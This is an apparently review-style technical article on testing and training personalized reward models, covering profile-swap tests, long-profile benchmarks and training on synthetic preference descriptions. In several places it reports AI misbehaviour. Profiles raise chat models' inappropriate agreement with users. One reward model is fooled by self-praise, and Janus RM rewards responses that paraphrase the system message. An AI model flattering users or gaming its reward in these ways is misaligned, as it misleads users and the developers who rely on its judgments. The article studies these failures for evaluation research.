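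In a further experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained systems after permanently replacing each user's history with a similar user's. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as for systems that used the real histories throughout. When they then gave the systems trained on borrowed histories the real ones, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The systems may have learned to use each borrowed history as an identifier, because it always accompanied the same user's answers, or they may have adapted to the kind of articles in the borrowed histories. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

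A reward model could also use profiles just to identify users. The small models that Wang and colleagues trained on past choices may have memorized their training data this way.

Research on personalized reward models often separates seen from unseen users. *LoRe* (2025), which learns a new user's preferences from a few examples, reports accuracy for 1,000 simulated users in each group, using nine labelled examples from each unseen user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits real users equally into seen and unseen groups. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) divides 723 people who rated chatbot responses into 280 for training, 65 for development and 378 for testing.

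The swap test is still needed when a reward model is tested on unseen users, because high accuracy on those users rules out memorized answers but not reliance on preferences that most people share. On Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues found that the best reward models got 70–75% of pairs right with no profile.

### Matching everything except what the user did

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) replace single records instead of whole profiles. Their system decides which records from a user's past to include in a prompt. Each record has a context, such as a product review, and the user's action, such as the star rating they gave. For each record, the researchers look for other users' records that match it in task, context, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date. They do not match on the action, so the replacement has a similar context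 but shows what another user did.

Let ℓ(S) be the average log-probability per token that the language model gives to the correct output when it reads profile S. Removing record d and then filling the gap gives two quantities:

Δ_user = ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without d)

Δ_donor = ℓ(S with a matched record in place of d) − ℓ(S without d)

A profile's specificity is the gain from the user's own profile minus the average gain from the matched replacements, with any negative gain counted as zero. For example, if the user's profile adds 0.05, one replacement adds 0.03 and another subtracts 0.01, the specificity is 0.05 − (0.03 + 0)/2 = 0.035. A profile can therefore have positive specificity only if it also beats having no profile. Otherwise, a harmful profile could have positive specificity just because the replacements were worse.

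Liu and colleagues then compared different kinds of replacement on six tasks, including film tagging and headline writing. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B.

| Source of the records | Quality index | Gain in log-probability over no profile |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 100.0 | 0.041 |
| Other users, matched | 99.1 | 0.024 |
| Other users, random | 98.5 | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 |

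Replacing the user's records with matched records from other people preserved 59% of the gain in log-probability. That share of the gain therefore came from having relevant examples in the prompt, whoever they belonged to. The other 41% is a reasonable estimate of what the user's own behaviour added, but it excludes the 12.5% of records for which Liu and colleagues found no match, and those may be the most distinctive.

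The log-probabilities separate the conditions much more clearly than the quality index, which changed by only 2 points in all. Accuracy can be just as insensitive. In the news experiment, replacing one or two of the six articles never changed accuracy by more than about half a point, even with a random donor, although replacing all six lowered it by 10.1 points. A tester who replaces single records in a reward model's input should therefore look at the change in the margin rather than at whether the verdict flips.

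This design fits reward models that take a user's past choices as input. The test would replace a past choice with another user's choice between similar responses to a similar prompt. The topic would stay nearly the same, so a change in the margin would be better evidence that the model uses the choice itself.

### A matching profile can make responses worse

A large difference between matched and mismatched profiles is not always desirable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 chat models for inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing what a user says when the model should correct or question it. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw such agreement from a model talking to a particular fictional user.

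Putting that user's one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different fictional user made little difference, so a profile alone was not enough to cause the increase.

Each message targets one fictional user, so another user's profile describes the wrong person and is probably also less relevant to the message, a common weakness of swap tests. Using the profile of a user with the same interests but different opinions would help to separate these two effects. There is also some evidence that inappropriate agreement can rise without information about the right user. Long conversations involving a fictional user raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points without any profile, even when the conversations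 came from a different fictional user. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points.

These tests are of chat models, but reward models could have the same problem. If a test's correct answers are the choices of users who enjoy being agreed with, a reward model can gain accuracy by using the profile to infer what each user wants to hear. Its accuracy would then fall when profiles are swapped, which would look like a good result. Detecting the problem would require labels that distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement.

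### Swap tests on judges and reward models

Few swap tests have used judges or reward models directly. The clearest is in *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, answering "A", "B" or "neutral". Judge models then saw one to eight of an annotator's past judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasoning or a log of their clicks, and predicted that person's answers to new pairs. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all well behind the current frontier.

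For the swap, He and colleagues supplied examples from other annotators and kept everything else fixed. The table averages over all judges and kinds of example. The figures with examples cover the 84% of cases where a swap was possible, while those without cover all cases.

| Task | No examples | Other annotators' examples | Own examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 45.2% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
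| Helpfulness | 49.6% | 47.1% | 51.5% |

Differences in topic are a smaller problem here than in most swap tests. The researchers, rather than the annotators, chose the conversations, so the annotators' examples should not differ much in subject. He and colleagues also balanced the examples between the possible answers, so a judge could not rely on how often each person said "neutral". The drops of 2.8 and 4.4 points, both statistically significant, are therefore fairly good evidence that judges can pick up something about an individual's preferences.

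The reward models pick up little from the profiles. Three people judged each pair, and an annotator differed from the majority on 20.2% of harmlessness pairs and 23.3% of helpfulness pairs. When one of the three dissents, two of the three possible pairings of annotators disagree, so any two annotators disagreed on at least 40% of harmlessness pairs and 47% of helpfulness pairs. A perfect judge's accuracy would fall by about that many percentage points if it were given another user's profile. Nobody knows how close to perfect a judge could get, because He and colleagues did not ask annotators to repeat their judgments.

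The helpfulness result also follows the same pattern as the news experiment. The swap lowered performance by 4.4 points, but over all the cases, an annotator's own examples improved on a judge without examples by only 1.4 points. A rule that always gives each person's most common answer, regardless of the responses, did about as well as the judges. The judges scored 1.9 points lower than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

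He and colleagues put more weight on the cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges predicted the annotator's answer in 36.7% of these cases for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. A rule that follows the majority would get none of them right, but picking one of the three answers at random would get 33% right, so this is weak support.

Hong and colleagues came closest to a swap test on a fine-tuned reward model when they scrambled the profile, which removed 57% of its effect overall. They estimate that genuine matching between profile and user accounts for 66% of the effect among users who often give feedback, but only 34% among those who give none.

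### Choosing donors for a reward model

The tester first has to decide what the original user and the donor should have in common. Romanova and colleagues matched article categories, which suits a test of whether a history holds anything beyond its categories. For a reward model, the equivalent is to match the subject of the prompts and responses. The tester should not match users' choices or stated preferences, because a donor with the same preferences should produce no drop even in a perfect model. The best donor has asked about the same things but would choose the other response. With simulated users, the tester can calculate both users' choices for every pair and select the pairs where they differ. With real users, the tester can use pairs that both people have judged to estimate how often they disagree.

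The tester must never use the correct answer to the test pair to choose a donor if that answer would be unavailable for an ordinary user. Selecting disputed pairs uses the users' choices, so results on those pairs belong in a separate table from the overall accuracy. The tester should also check whether the test prompt, or something nearly identical, appears in either profile.

How similar two users appear depends on the embedding model. When Romanova and colleagues rebuilt their donors with a different model, the drop for similar users rose from 3.6 to 4.0 points and the drop for composites rose from 1.2 to 1.7. Differences of this size matter when the whole effect is a point or two, so it is worth building the donors with at least two embedding models.

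All of a user's pairs should be on the same side of the train-test split, and donor profiles should also come from held-out users. If the model saw a donor in training, that donor's profile might trigger memorized answers, and the drop after the swap would then measure recognition of the donor.

Developers who train on swapped profiles, for instance to teach a model that mismatched profiles carry no information, should draw a new donor for every example. If each user has one permanent donor, the model can learn to identify the user by the donor's profile. It can also learn to identify a user by their own profile if the text never changes. Sampling different records each time, or rewording the profile, makes this harder. These measures don't help with a model like the one Kirk and colleagues trained, which looks up an embedding by user ID. That model has no individual embedding for a new person,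 so it uses a generic one.

A tester can report the average drop with only a few pairs per user, but needs many more to tell which users the profiles help. Romanova and colleagues had about five articles per user, and a tenth of the users appeared to account for 51% of the total effect. But when they reassigned the results to users at random, the effect looked almost as concentrated.

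## Giving the model a long profile

A deployed assistant may store hundreds of facts about a user, of which only one or two matter for a given question. A reward model that follows a single clear preference may fail to follow the same preference in the middle of a long profile. To measure this, the tester runs the same pairs twice, once with the full profile and once in the relevant-only condition, where the model gets only the parts of the profile that determine which response the user would prefer.

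### Inferring, finding and applying a preference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to believe in God, and one reply favors a secular life while the other favors faith. The user's profile includes the statement "God is not important in my life", so the secular reply should win. A reward model can still choose the other reply. It may fail to find the statement among 200 others. It may find the statement but fail to apply it, either because it misreads the replies or because, without the profile, it scores the religious reply so much higher that the statement doesn't reverse the ranking. If the profile is only a record of the user's past questions, the model may fail to infer that religion matters little to this person.

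A different comparison isolates each failure:

| Failure | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Applying | The relevant-only condition against perfect accuracy |
| Finding | The full profile against the relevant-only condition |
| Inferring | Evidence of a preference against a plain statement of it, at similar length |

These comparisons work only if the same model judges the same pairs each time. RPR allows the comparison that tests whether a model can infer a criterion, because its scenarios imply one without stating it.

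The drop from the relevant-only condition to the full profile understates how often a model misses the deciding statement, because it can still guess. Suppose a model is always right in the relevant-only condition, misses the statement on a share m of pairs in the full profile, and guesses correctly on half of those. Its accuracy with the full profile is then

accuracy = 1 − m/2

At 75% accuracy, m is 50%, so the model missed the statement on half the pairs.

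A model can also reach the right answer without finding the deciding statement, since people who say that God is unimportant to them tend to give other secular answers too. The tester can check for this by deleting only that statement from the profile. If accuracy barely changes, the model was inferring the preference from the other statements.

### One deciding statement among 200

The main test of long profiles is EVALUESTEER, which Ghate and colleagues published in October 2025. They took 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family, immigration and trust in institutions. Each profile is one respondent's answers, rewritten as about 200 plain statements. They also made 16 style profiles, one for each combination of long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. Pairing each value profile with each style profile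 gives 288 users.

For the prompts, they matched 24 survey statements to questions that people had asked chatbots. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each question, one agreeing with the survey statement and one leaning against it, and then rewrote both in the different styles. Three annotators checked 200 replies and found 98.6% acceptable.

Each combination of user, question and style dimension has six pairs, which gives 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs in total. In four of the six, the replies take different stances, and the correct one matches the user's values. In the other two, the replies take the same stance, and the correct one is in the user's preferred style.

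Accuracy for the best of the six models rose from 42% with no profile to just under 75% with the full profile, compared with over 99% in the relevant-only condition. By the formula above, a gap this large could mean that the model missed the deciding information on about half the pairs.

However, the 99% follows from how Ghate and colleagues selected the conversations. They kept one for testing only if GPT-4.1 chose every correct reply when it saw only the relevant statements. This filter shows that the pairs are answerable, but GPT-4.1 is not one of the six models, and the 11 prompt settings listed for those six do not include a relevant-only condition. The best of the six, the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, might get some pairs wrong even with the deciding statement alone. The 25-point gap therefore combines failures to find the statement with failures to apply it, and may also reflect a difference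 in ability between the two models. Running GPT-4.1-Mini in the relevant-only condition would separate these causes.

The results for partial profiles offer some evidence that the value statements cause most of the difficulty. A perfect judge that saw only the user's values would have to guess on the two style pairs and would score 5 out of 6, or 83%. A perfect judge that saw only the style preferences would score 67%, assuming the labels stay the same in every setting. It would be right on both style pairs and on the value pair where the preferred style comes with the correct stance, but wrong on the value pair where the two conflict. On the other two value pairs, where both responses have the same style, it would be right half the time.

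When the judges reasoned before answering, GPT-4.1-Mini scored 67.4% with values alone and 60.5% with style alone. It achieved 52% of the possible gain over chance from the 200 value statements and 63% from the four style statements. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, these shares were 39% and 70%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B also did better with style by this measure. A long list makes the deciding value harder to find, but it may also be harder to recognize a stance in a reply than to see that the reply is short.

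Two related studies tested models that weren't acting as reward models. In *PACIFIC* (2026), raising the number of a user's preferences in the prompt from 5 to 25 lowered accuracy from 61.75% to 59.5%, so the longer list may have done slight harm. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether ten models could tell when a remembered preference suits the situation. All ten could recover every target preference when asked for it, but they still used preferences in situations where they didn't belong. An auditor could likewise ask a judge to quote the statement that decides a case. When the judge chooses the wrong reply, the quote would show whether it failed to find the preference or found it but failed to apply it.

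### Default leanings and style against values

Without a profile, the six models in EVALUESTEER share many default preferences. They favour replies in which God has little importance and which show little national pride or respect for authority, and they put self-expression and quality of life above economic and physical security. They differ on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. In style, they tend to prefer replies that are cold, formal or hard to read, and most of them also favour long and confident replies.

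The value leanings explain little of the 25-point gap. Across the prompt settings, the models were only 1 to 2 points more accurate for users with secular values than for users with traditional ones. A profile stating a traditional view seems to outweigh the secular default about as often as a secular profile reinforces it.

Style had a larger effect. Ghate and colleagues looked at pairs in which one reply matched the user's values but used a style the user disliked, and the other matched the user's preferred style but not their values. The prompt did not say which mattered more. On average, the models chose the reply with the preferred style roughly 66% of the time and the one with the matching values 34%, a gap of 32.83 percentage points. The gap was widest, at 46.6 points, for one of the fine-tuned Skywork reward models.

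This imbalance could have arisen because the style preferences fill four lines and the values about 200. Ghate and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four statements of each kind, including at least one relevant value statement. The models still favoured style. A model is unlikely to overlook a relevant statement among only four, so the models seem to find the relevant values but give them too little weight.

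If the prompt doesn't specify whether style or values come first, choosing style may not be an error, since a user who asked for short answers might prefer a short reply with a slightly disagreeable stance. But the benchmark counts the reply that matches the user's values as correct. One pair in six has this conflict, so a model that chooses style in 66% of conflicts loses about 11 points of overall accuracy. The settings that tell the model to put values first are a better measure of how well it uses a long profile.

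### Step-by-step reasoning helps some judges

Ghate and colleagues also prompted the four judges to reason before choosing, first by identifying the parts of the profile most relevant to the question and then by comparing both replies with those parts. The table gives accuracy with the full profile of values and style.

| Judge | No priority given | With reasoning | Values first | With reasoning |
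|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.4% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.3% | 62.8% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3% | 55.4% | 59.6% | 54.5% |

These figures apply to pairs built around length, reading difficulty and confidence. Most models scored about 3 points lower on pairs built around warmth. The published accuracies for the first three styles are almost identical, which is surprising for separate measurements, so the breakdown by style may contain an error.

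When values came first, reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by about 6 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by about 5. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell slightly, possibly because Ghate and colleagues had turned off its built-in thinking and limited its output to 800 tokens. Reasoning made no judge more accurate when the profile contained only style preferences, which makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a judge search a long list.

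One example shows how reasoning can help. The user says God is not important to them but also wants children to learn religious faith at home. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1-Mini chose the reply that favoured faith. When it reasoned first, it quoted the deciding statement and chose correctly.

In another example, the question is about abortion. The judge's reasoning cites the user's views on religious teaching at home, working mothers and neighbours, but no statement about abortion itself. Either the profile contained no such statement or the judge missed it. The judge chose the right reply by inferring the user's view on abortion from the related views. Some of EVALUESTEER's accuracy therefore probably comes from successful inference, which the deletion test described above could measure.

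### Replacing stated preferences with a history

Personalized RewardBench, which Ma and colleagues published in April 2026, mainly tests whether a model can infer what a user wants now from the user's earlier posts. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle, and society and culture. The questions come from LaMP-QA, an existing dataset that also contains the users' earlier posts and, for each question, about five points the user wants the answer to cover. The profile consists of the ten earlier posts most relevant to the question. These posts show what the user has asked about but don't state the user's preferences.

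Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses to each question. Its instructions were to cover the user's points in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one. It had the user's history in both cases, so a reward model can't succeed just by picking the response that mentions the user's past.

One user asks whether to tell their supervisor that they are bored with their PhD. The points to cover include communicating with the supervisor and finding an alternative approach. The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected response recommends moving the research towards subjects that interest the user, but barely mentions the supervisor.

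The table compares several models that did not see the profile with an oracle, which was Gemini-3-Flash with the true list of points.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2-7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Oracle | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

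The highest score without a profile was 75.94%, which leaves only about 23 points for the profile to add. Ma and colleagues attribute the high score to an overlap between personal and general preferences. In the PhD example, almost any adviser would suggest talking to the supervisor.

The two responses also differ somewhat in general quality. On a five-point scale, annotators gave the chosen responses average helpfulness ratings of 4.89 to 4.97 across the three subject areas, and the rejected ones 4.30 to 4.55. The rejected responses scored lower on relevance and factual accuracy too. These gaps are much smaller than the gap on the user's own points, where the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5. Annotators could see the user's points, so a missing point may also have lowered their helpfulness rating. Even so, a reward model that prefers the more helpful response would gain some accuracy.

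Writing style also partly predicts which response was chosen. Ma and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or only features such as length and punctuation. These classifiers picked the chosen response 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above 50% and close to the scores of some reward models, although Ma and colleagues treat it as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. But when they paraphrased every response, the average accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so those models probably did not rely much on wording.

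### From a history to explicit criteria

Standard reward models became less accurate when given raw histories. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, where the models learned to score responses to prompts that never included a block of old posts. They trained a separate model, the planner, to read the question and the history and list the points the user probably wants covered. When the reward models received this list instead of the raw history, they regained the lost accuracy and often did better than they had with no profile.

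This suggests that inference was a large part of the difficulty, because the same history became useful once another model had turned it into criteria. However, the planner was trained on thousands of questions paired with their true points, so it may have learned what most people want from an answer to a given kind of question. Testing a planner given only the question would show how much of the improvement comes from the history, and swapping the profiles would show whether the history has to belong to the right user.

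The oracle scored 98–99%, so Gemini-3-Flash can apply the criteria when it is given them, even with ten of the user's old posts in the same input. But this ceiling again results from how the pairs were made. One response was written to cover the listed points and the other to avoid them, so the oracle only had to check which was which. A better reward model may not be able to close the whole gap between 76% and 98%, because some of a user's points may have no basis in the earlier posts, and no model could infer those reliably.

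*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests general response quality and gives a less circular comparison between inferring criteria and applying them. People wrote lists of criteria from the instruction alone. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, many of them chosen because the worse response is longer or better formatted. Judges that wrote their own criteria reached about 58% accuracy, and human criteria raised accuracy by about 27 points. The judges were far better at checking a response against good criteria than at working out the criteria themselves. The benchmark covers unstated requirements of a task, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly, and a person's individual tastes are probably harder to infer.

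### Fine-tuning with and without profiles

If reward models handle raw histories poorly because they were never trained on them, fine-tuning with profiles should help. Ma and colleagues tested this with five training methods and two sizes of Llama model. They trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using short user descriptions that a language model had written from each person's past questions. The table gives the unweighted average across the three subject areas.

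| Method | Llama 3B without profile | Llama 3B with profile | Llama 8B without profile | Llama 8B with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject for the 8B model, but in only 5 of 15 for the 3B model. The best average accuracy with a profile, 68.5%, was below the best without one. Several of the larger gains came from methods that performed poorly without a profile, such as PAL on the 8B model, which was at chance.

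The column headings are also misleading for the Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe models. In the technical appendix, Ma and colleagues explain that the versions "without" a profile still received profile-like information about the user, and the versions "with" a profile added a summary of the user's history. For these two methods, the table therefore shows the effect of adding that summary, and it can't show whether user information helps at all.

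GPO provides a cleaner comparison because its version without a profile received only the question and the responses. Adding the profile raised its average accuracy by 2.1 points on the 3B model and 1.0 point on the 8B model. These small gains suggest that a reward model can learn to make some use of a user description. The models were trained and tested on different users and comparisons, so training on data closer to the test data might increase the gains.

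### Profiles and the preferences of real users

In both benchmarks, a rule chosen by the researchers determines the correct response. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a model wrote one answer using nine stored facts about the person and another without them. The main analysis covers the 291 pairs in which the person found one answer much better.

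Skywork-Reward-V2, a fine-tuned reward model, matched people's choices on 58.8% of these pairs when given only the question and answers, and on 52.9% when also given the stored facts. Always choosing the answer written without those facts would have scored 55.0%. The 5.9-point drop is about 17 pairs, so its size is uncertain, but the model's choices changed a lot. With the facts, it chose the personalized answer 81.1% of the time, while people preferred that answer 45.0% of the time.

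A model with those two rates would agree with people on 47% of pairs even if its choices had nothing to do with theirs. The actual figure was 52.9%, so the model showed little ability to tell when people welcomed personalization. It may instead have favoured any answer that repeated something from its input. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar tendency in models that write responses. In one example, a user who likes lively gatherings asks about a moody cat, and the stored preference makes words such as "reunion" much more likely to appear in the answer. A reward model with the same tendency would favour an answer containing those words.

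Giving GPT-5.2 a list of criteria about appropriate use of personal facts raised its accuracy as a judge only from 58.1% to 59.6%. Learning the weight of each criterion from people's choices worked better, with an accuracy of 72.8%. Most of that improvement came from general features of the answers, such as headings and length. A version with only those features scored 67.0%, and three features about the use of personal facts added the other 5.8 points.

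For real users, the ceiling is also much lower than 99%. Ten participants judged the same answers again three days later. In the 46 cases where they had originally called one answer much better, they preferred it again 34 times (73.9%). The sample is small, but it suggests that a reward model scoring about 74% on these pairs would agree with people about as often as they agree with themselves.

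## Training on many synthetic preference descriptions

Ma and colleagues got only small, uneven gains from fine-tuning on user descriptions. Other developers have trained reward models on much larger sets of descriptions, mostly generated by language models. The results depend heavily on how developers build the training pairs, because with some pairs a model can do well in training without using the descriptions at all.

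### How a model can lower its loss without reading

Suppose response y1 is the right choice under a share q of the descriptions that accompany a prompt. A model that ignores them gives y1 its default margin M0 every time. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −q log σ(M0) − (1 − q) log σ(−M0)

This is smallest at M0 = log(q / (1 − q)), where the model's predicted chance of y1 winning equals q.

| Share of descriptions under which y1 wins (q) | Best default margin | Loss without reading |
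|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 100% | No upper limit | Approaches 0 |

A model that gives both responses a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. At q = 95%, it can remove most of that loss with a good default. Training then does little to make it learn anything else, because the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the margin has a size of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. That is only 0.05 on nineteen examples out of twenty. It is 0.95 on the twentieth, but the model can memorize such exceptions if they are rare.

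Opposed descriptions set q to 50%. The best default margin is then zero, and the model can lower its loss only through the description's contribution D(z) or by memorizing the training set. Showing the model one of the two descriptions, drawn at random for each pair, is enough, since each response is then equally likely to be the right one. Training for a single pass leaves the model little opportunity to memorize which response won.

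### Negated principles

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, produced opposed labels by negating written principles. They wanted a reward model whose preferences a developer could change during a chatbot's training by editing a list of principles. They built the training data in four steps:

1. A chatbot based on Llama 2 70B wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 prompts.
2. The same chatbot compared the two responses under each principle. Its preference score was the log-probability of answering "A" minus that of answering "B", averaged over both orders.
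3. For each prompt, the researchers drew several principles at random and replaced some of them with negative versions. The negative version of the conciseness principle asks for a response that avoids addressing the task directly.
4. The principle with the largest difference in preference score determined the label.

Suppose conciseness favours response A by 2.0 and honesty favours response B by 0.5. The label is A. If the conciseness principle is negated, its score becomes −2.0 and the label becomes B, although the prompt and responses are the same. A model with a fixed preference between the two responses therefore cannot predict both labels correctly. However, the honesty principle does not affect either label, so a model trained on such data learns to find the most decisive principle rather than to weigh several.

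The table gives the reward model's accuracy on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column reuses the helpfulness pairs with a sentence of self-praise added to the response. The first row is for the model trained only on existing preference data, before it was trained on principles.

| Principles in the input | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Self-praise added |
|---|---|---|---|
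| None (earlier model) | 71.8% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 64.1% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 59.2% | 71.2% | 15.0% |
| Do not comment on your own response | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |

Changing the principles from safety to helpfulness raised accuracy on helpfulness by 12.9 points and lowered accuracy on harmlessness by 7.1, so the model responds to principles in the right direction. But the best score on each is within a point of the earlier model's score without any principles.

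The effect was largest in the self-praise test, where replacing the helpfulness principles with the ban on self-comment raised accuracy by 72.5 points, so at least that share of verdicts changed. But the earlier model scored 56.3% with no such warning. Training on synthetic preferences seems to have made the model much easier to fool with self-praise, and the labels may be the cause. The chatbot that supplied them got only about 20% of the self-praise pairs right when Sun and colleagues asked it to compare the responses. Developers can correct a fault like this with a written principle, but they have to notice it first.

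The principles had a smaller effect on chatbots trained with the reward model. Llama 2 70B answered 93% of harmlessness questions correctly after training with harmlessness principles and 88% after training with helpfulness principles. The benchmark has only about 58 harmlessness questions, so the difference is about three answers.

### Rejecting a good answer written for someone else

The Multifaceted Collection (Lee et al., 2024) has 65,653 instructions with three system messages each, or about 197,000 messages in all. The messages come from a hierarchy of values. The researchers wrote the first values by hand, and GPT-4 Turbo generated many more from those examples.

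| Level | Example | Written by hand | In the finished collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Informativeness | 4 | 4 |
| Subdimension | Creativity | 18 | 6,027 |
| Value | Shows several ways to solve the problem | 107 | 797,904 |

The other three dimensions are style, background knowledge and harmlessness. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of values, each with one value per dimension. It turned each set into a system message and wrote a response that followed that message. To make a training pair, Lee and colleagues selected one message and labelled its response as chosen. As the rejected response, they used one written for a different message for the same instruction.

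Both responses answer the instruction and come from the same model, so neither should be much better in general. Apart from chance, a response is also chosen as often as it is rejected. The design therefore keeps q near 50% without anyone having to write directly opposed criteria.

The labels are the weak point because they assume that each response fits its own system message best. Human annotators checked reference answers in Multifaceted Bench, a test set that Lee and colleagues made by a similar process. They judged 70% to be good and 23.7% to follow the instruction but not the system message. The training data had no such check and probably contain similar failures. In these cases, a label can still be right if the rejected response fits the system message even less.

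Lee and colleagues used the pairs to train Janus RM, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In PPO training, it gave high rewards to responses that simply paraphrased the system message. The training pairs encourage this shortcut. A response written for a system message is likely to share more words with it than a response written for a different one, so the chosen response is often the one with more word overlap.

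Lee and colleagues report that they stopped the paraphrasing by adding a second stage of training on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness. This stage may also have strengthened the model's default preferences, since a model can learn those comparisons without any description of the user.

Janus RM chose the best of 64 responses on Multifaceted Bench, and GPT-4 Turbo graded its choices from 1 to 5 against criteria based on the system message. The average score rose from 4.14 to 4.28 for one response-writing model and from 4.24 to 4.31 for another. These gains are modest for 64 attempts, and a reward model that ignored the system message could have produced part of them by selecting clearer or more thorough answers. Repeating the selection with the system message hidden from Janus RM would show how much of the gain depends on the message.

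### What fine-tuning on opposed descriptions changed

Pitis and colleagues (2024) used far fewer examples but tested the result more thoroughly. They fine-tuned Mistral RM, an ordinary reward model with 7 billion parameters, for one pass on about 34,000 examples. Of these, 10,167 had RPR criteria and 10,167 had RPR scenarios, with one description drawn at random from each opposed pair. The other 13,333 were ordinary preferences from UltraFeedback with vague descriptions, such as "Overall quality" or "N/A", so that the model would also learn to use its default when a description gives no specific guidance.

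The table compares the two models when both receive the description.

| Test | Mistral RM | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| RPR criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| RPR scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Five user profiles, average | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Preference Bench | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| Nonsense criterion, Preference Bench (target 50%) | 80.8% | 54.2% |
| Nonsense criterion, Chatbot Arena (target 50%) | 66.7% | 53.5% |
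| Negative criterion, Preference Bench (lower is better) | 50.5% | 29.3% |
| Negative criterion, Chatbot Arena (lower is better) | 64.8% | 51.8% |

These gains come from the descriptions. Without descriptions, training raised accuracy only from 51.0% to 51.1% on RPR and from 51.6% to 51.7% on Multifaceted Bench. The 10.8-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is the best evidence of generalization, because a different team built that test and the model had not been trained on its data. But the descriptions and responses in both datasets were generated by versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so some of the gain could come from familiarity with GPT-4 Turbo's style.

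In the profile results, accuracy rose most for the third and fourth users, whose preferences often contradict the model's defaults. It rose by 15.4 and 16.0 points for these two, and by 3.1 to 8.2 points for the other three.

Even after fine-tuning, the model's default preferences still strongly influenced its verdicts on human preference data. The model agreed with 77.2% of Chatbot Arena choices without a description and 51.8% under the negative criterion, so at least 29% of its verdicts were the same in both conditions. The equivalent minimum for Mistral RM before fine-tuning was 42%.

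Pitis and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a 2-billion-parameter reward model based on Gemma. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 96.8% on RPR criteria and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench. The small fine-tuned model beat the original Mistral RM on RPR and matched it on Multifaceted Bench, but remained behind on most of the general preference tests.

### Training on principles without opposing them

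Two methods from 2025 train reward models on principles but do not make the preferred response reverse when the principle changes. Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything-8B on 150 hand-written principles and about 4,000 ranked lists of responses, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. In each list, every writer tried to follow the same principle. Stronger writers often do this better, so general quality partly predicts the ranking.

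RewardAnything relied more on the training method to make the model use the principle. The model writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks every response. It was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces the better ones. Accuracy accounted for 85% of the reward and correct formatting for 15%. The accuracy reward penalized the model more for reversing the order of two responses of very different quality than of two similar ones.

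Starting from Qwen3-8B, training raised accuracy on RABench from 71.3% to 81.9%. Each of the following versions changes one part of the method:

| Version | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9% |
| No format reward | 78.5% |
| Reward for exact matches only | 78.2% |
| No written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| Pairs instead of ranked lists | 73.2% |
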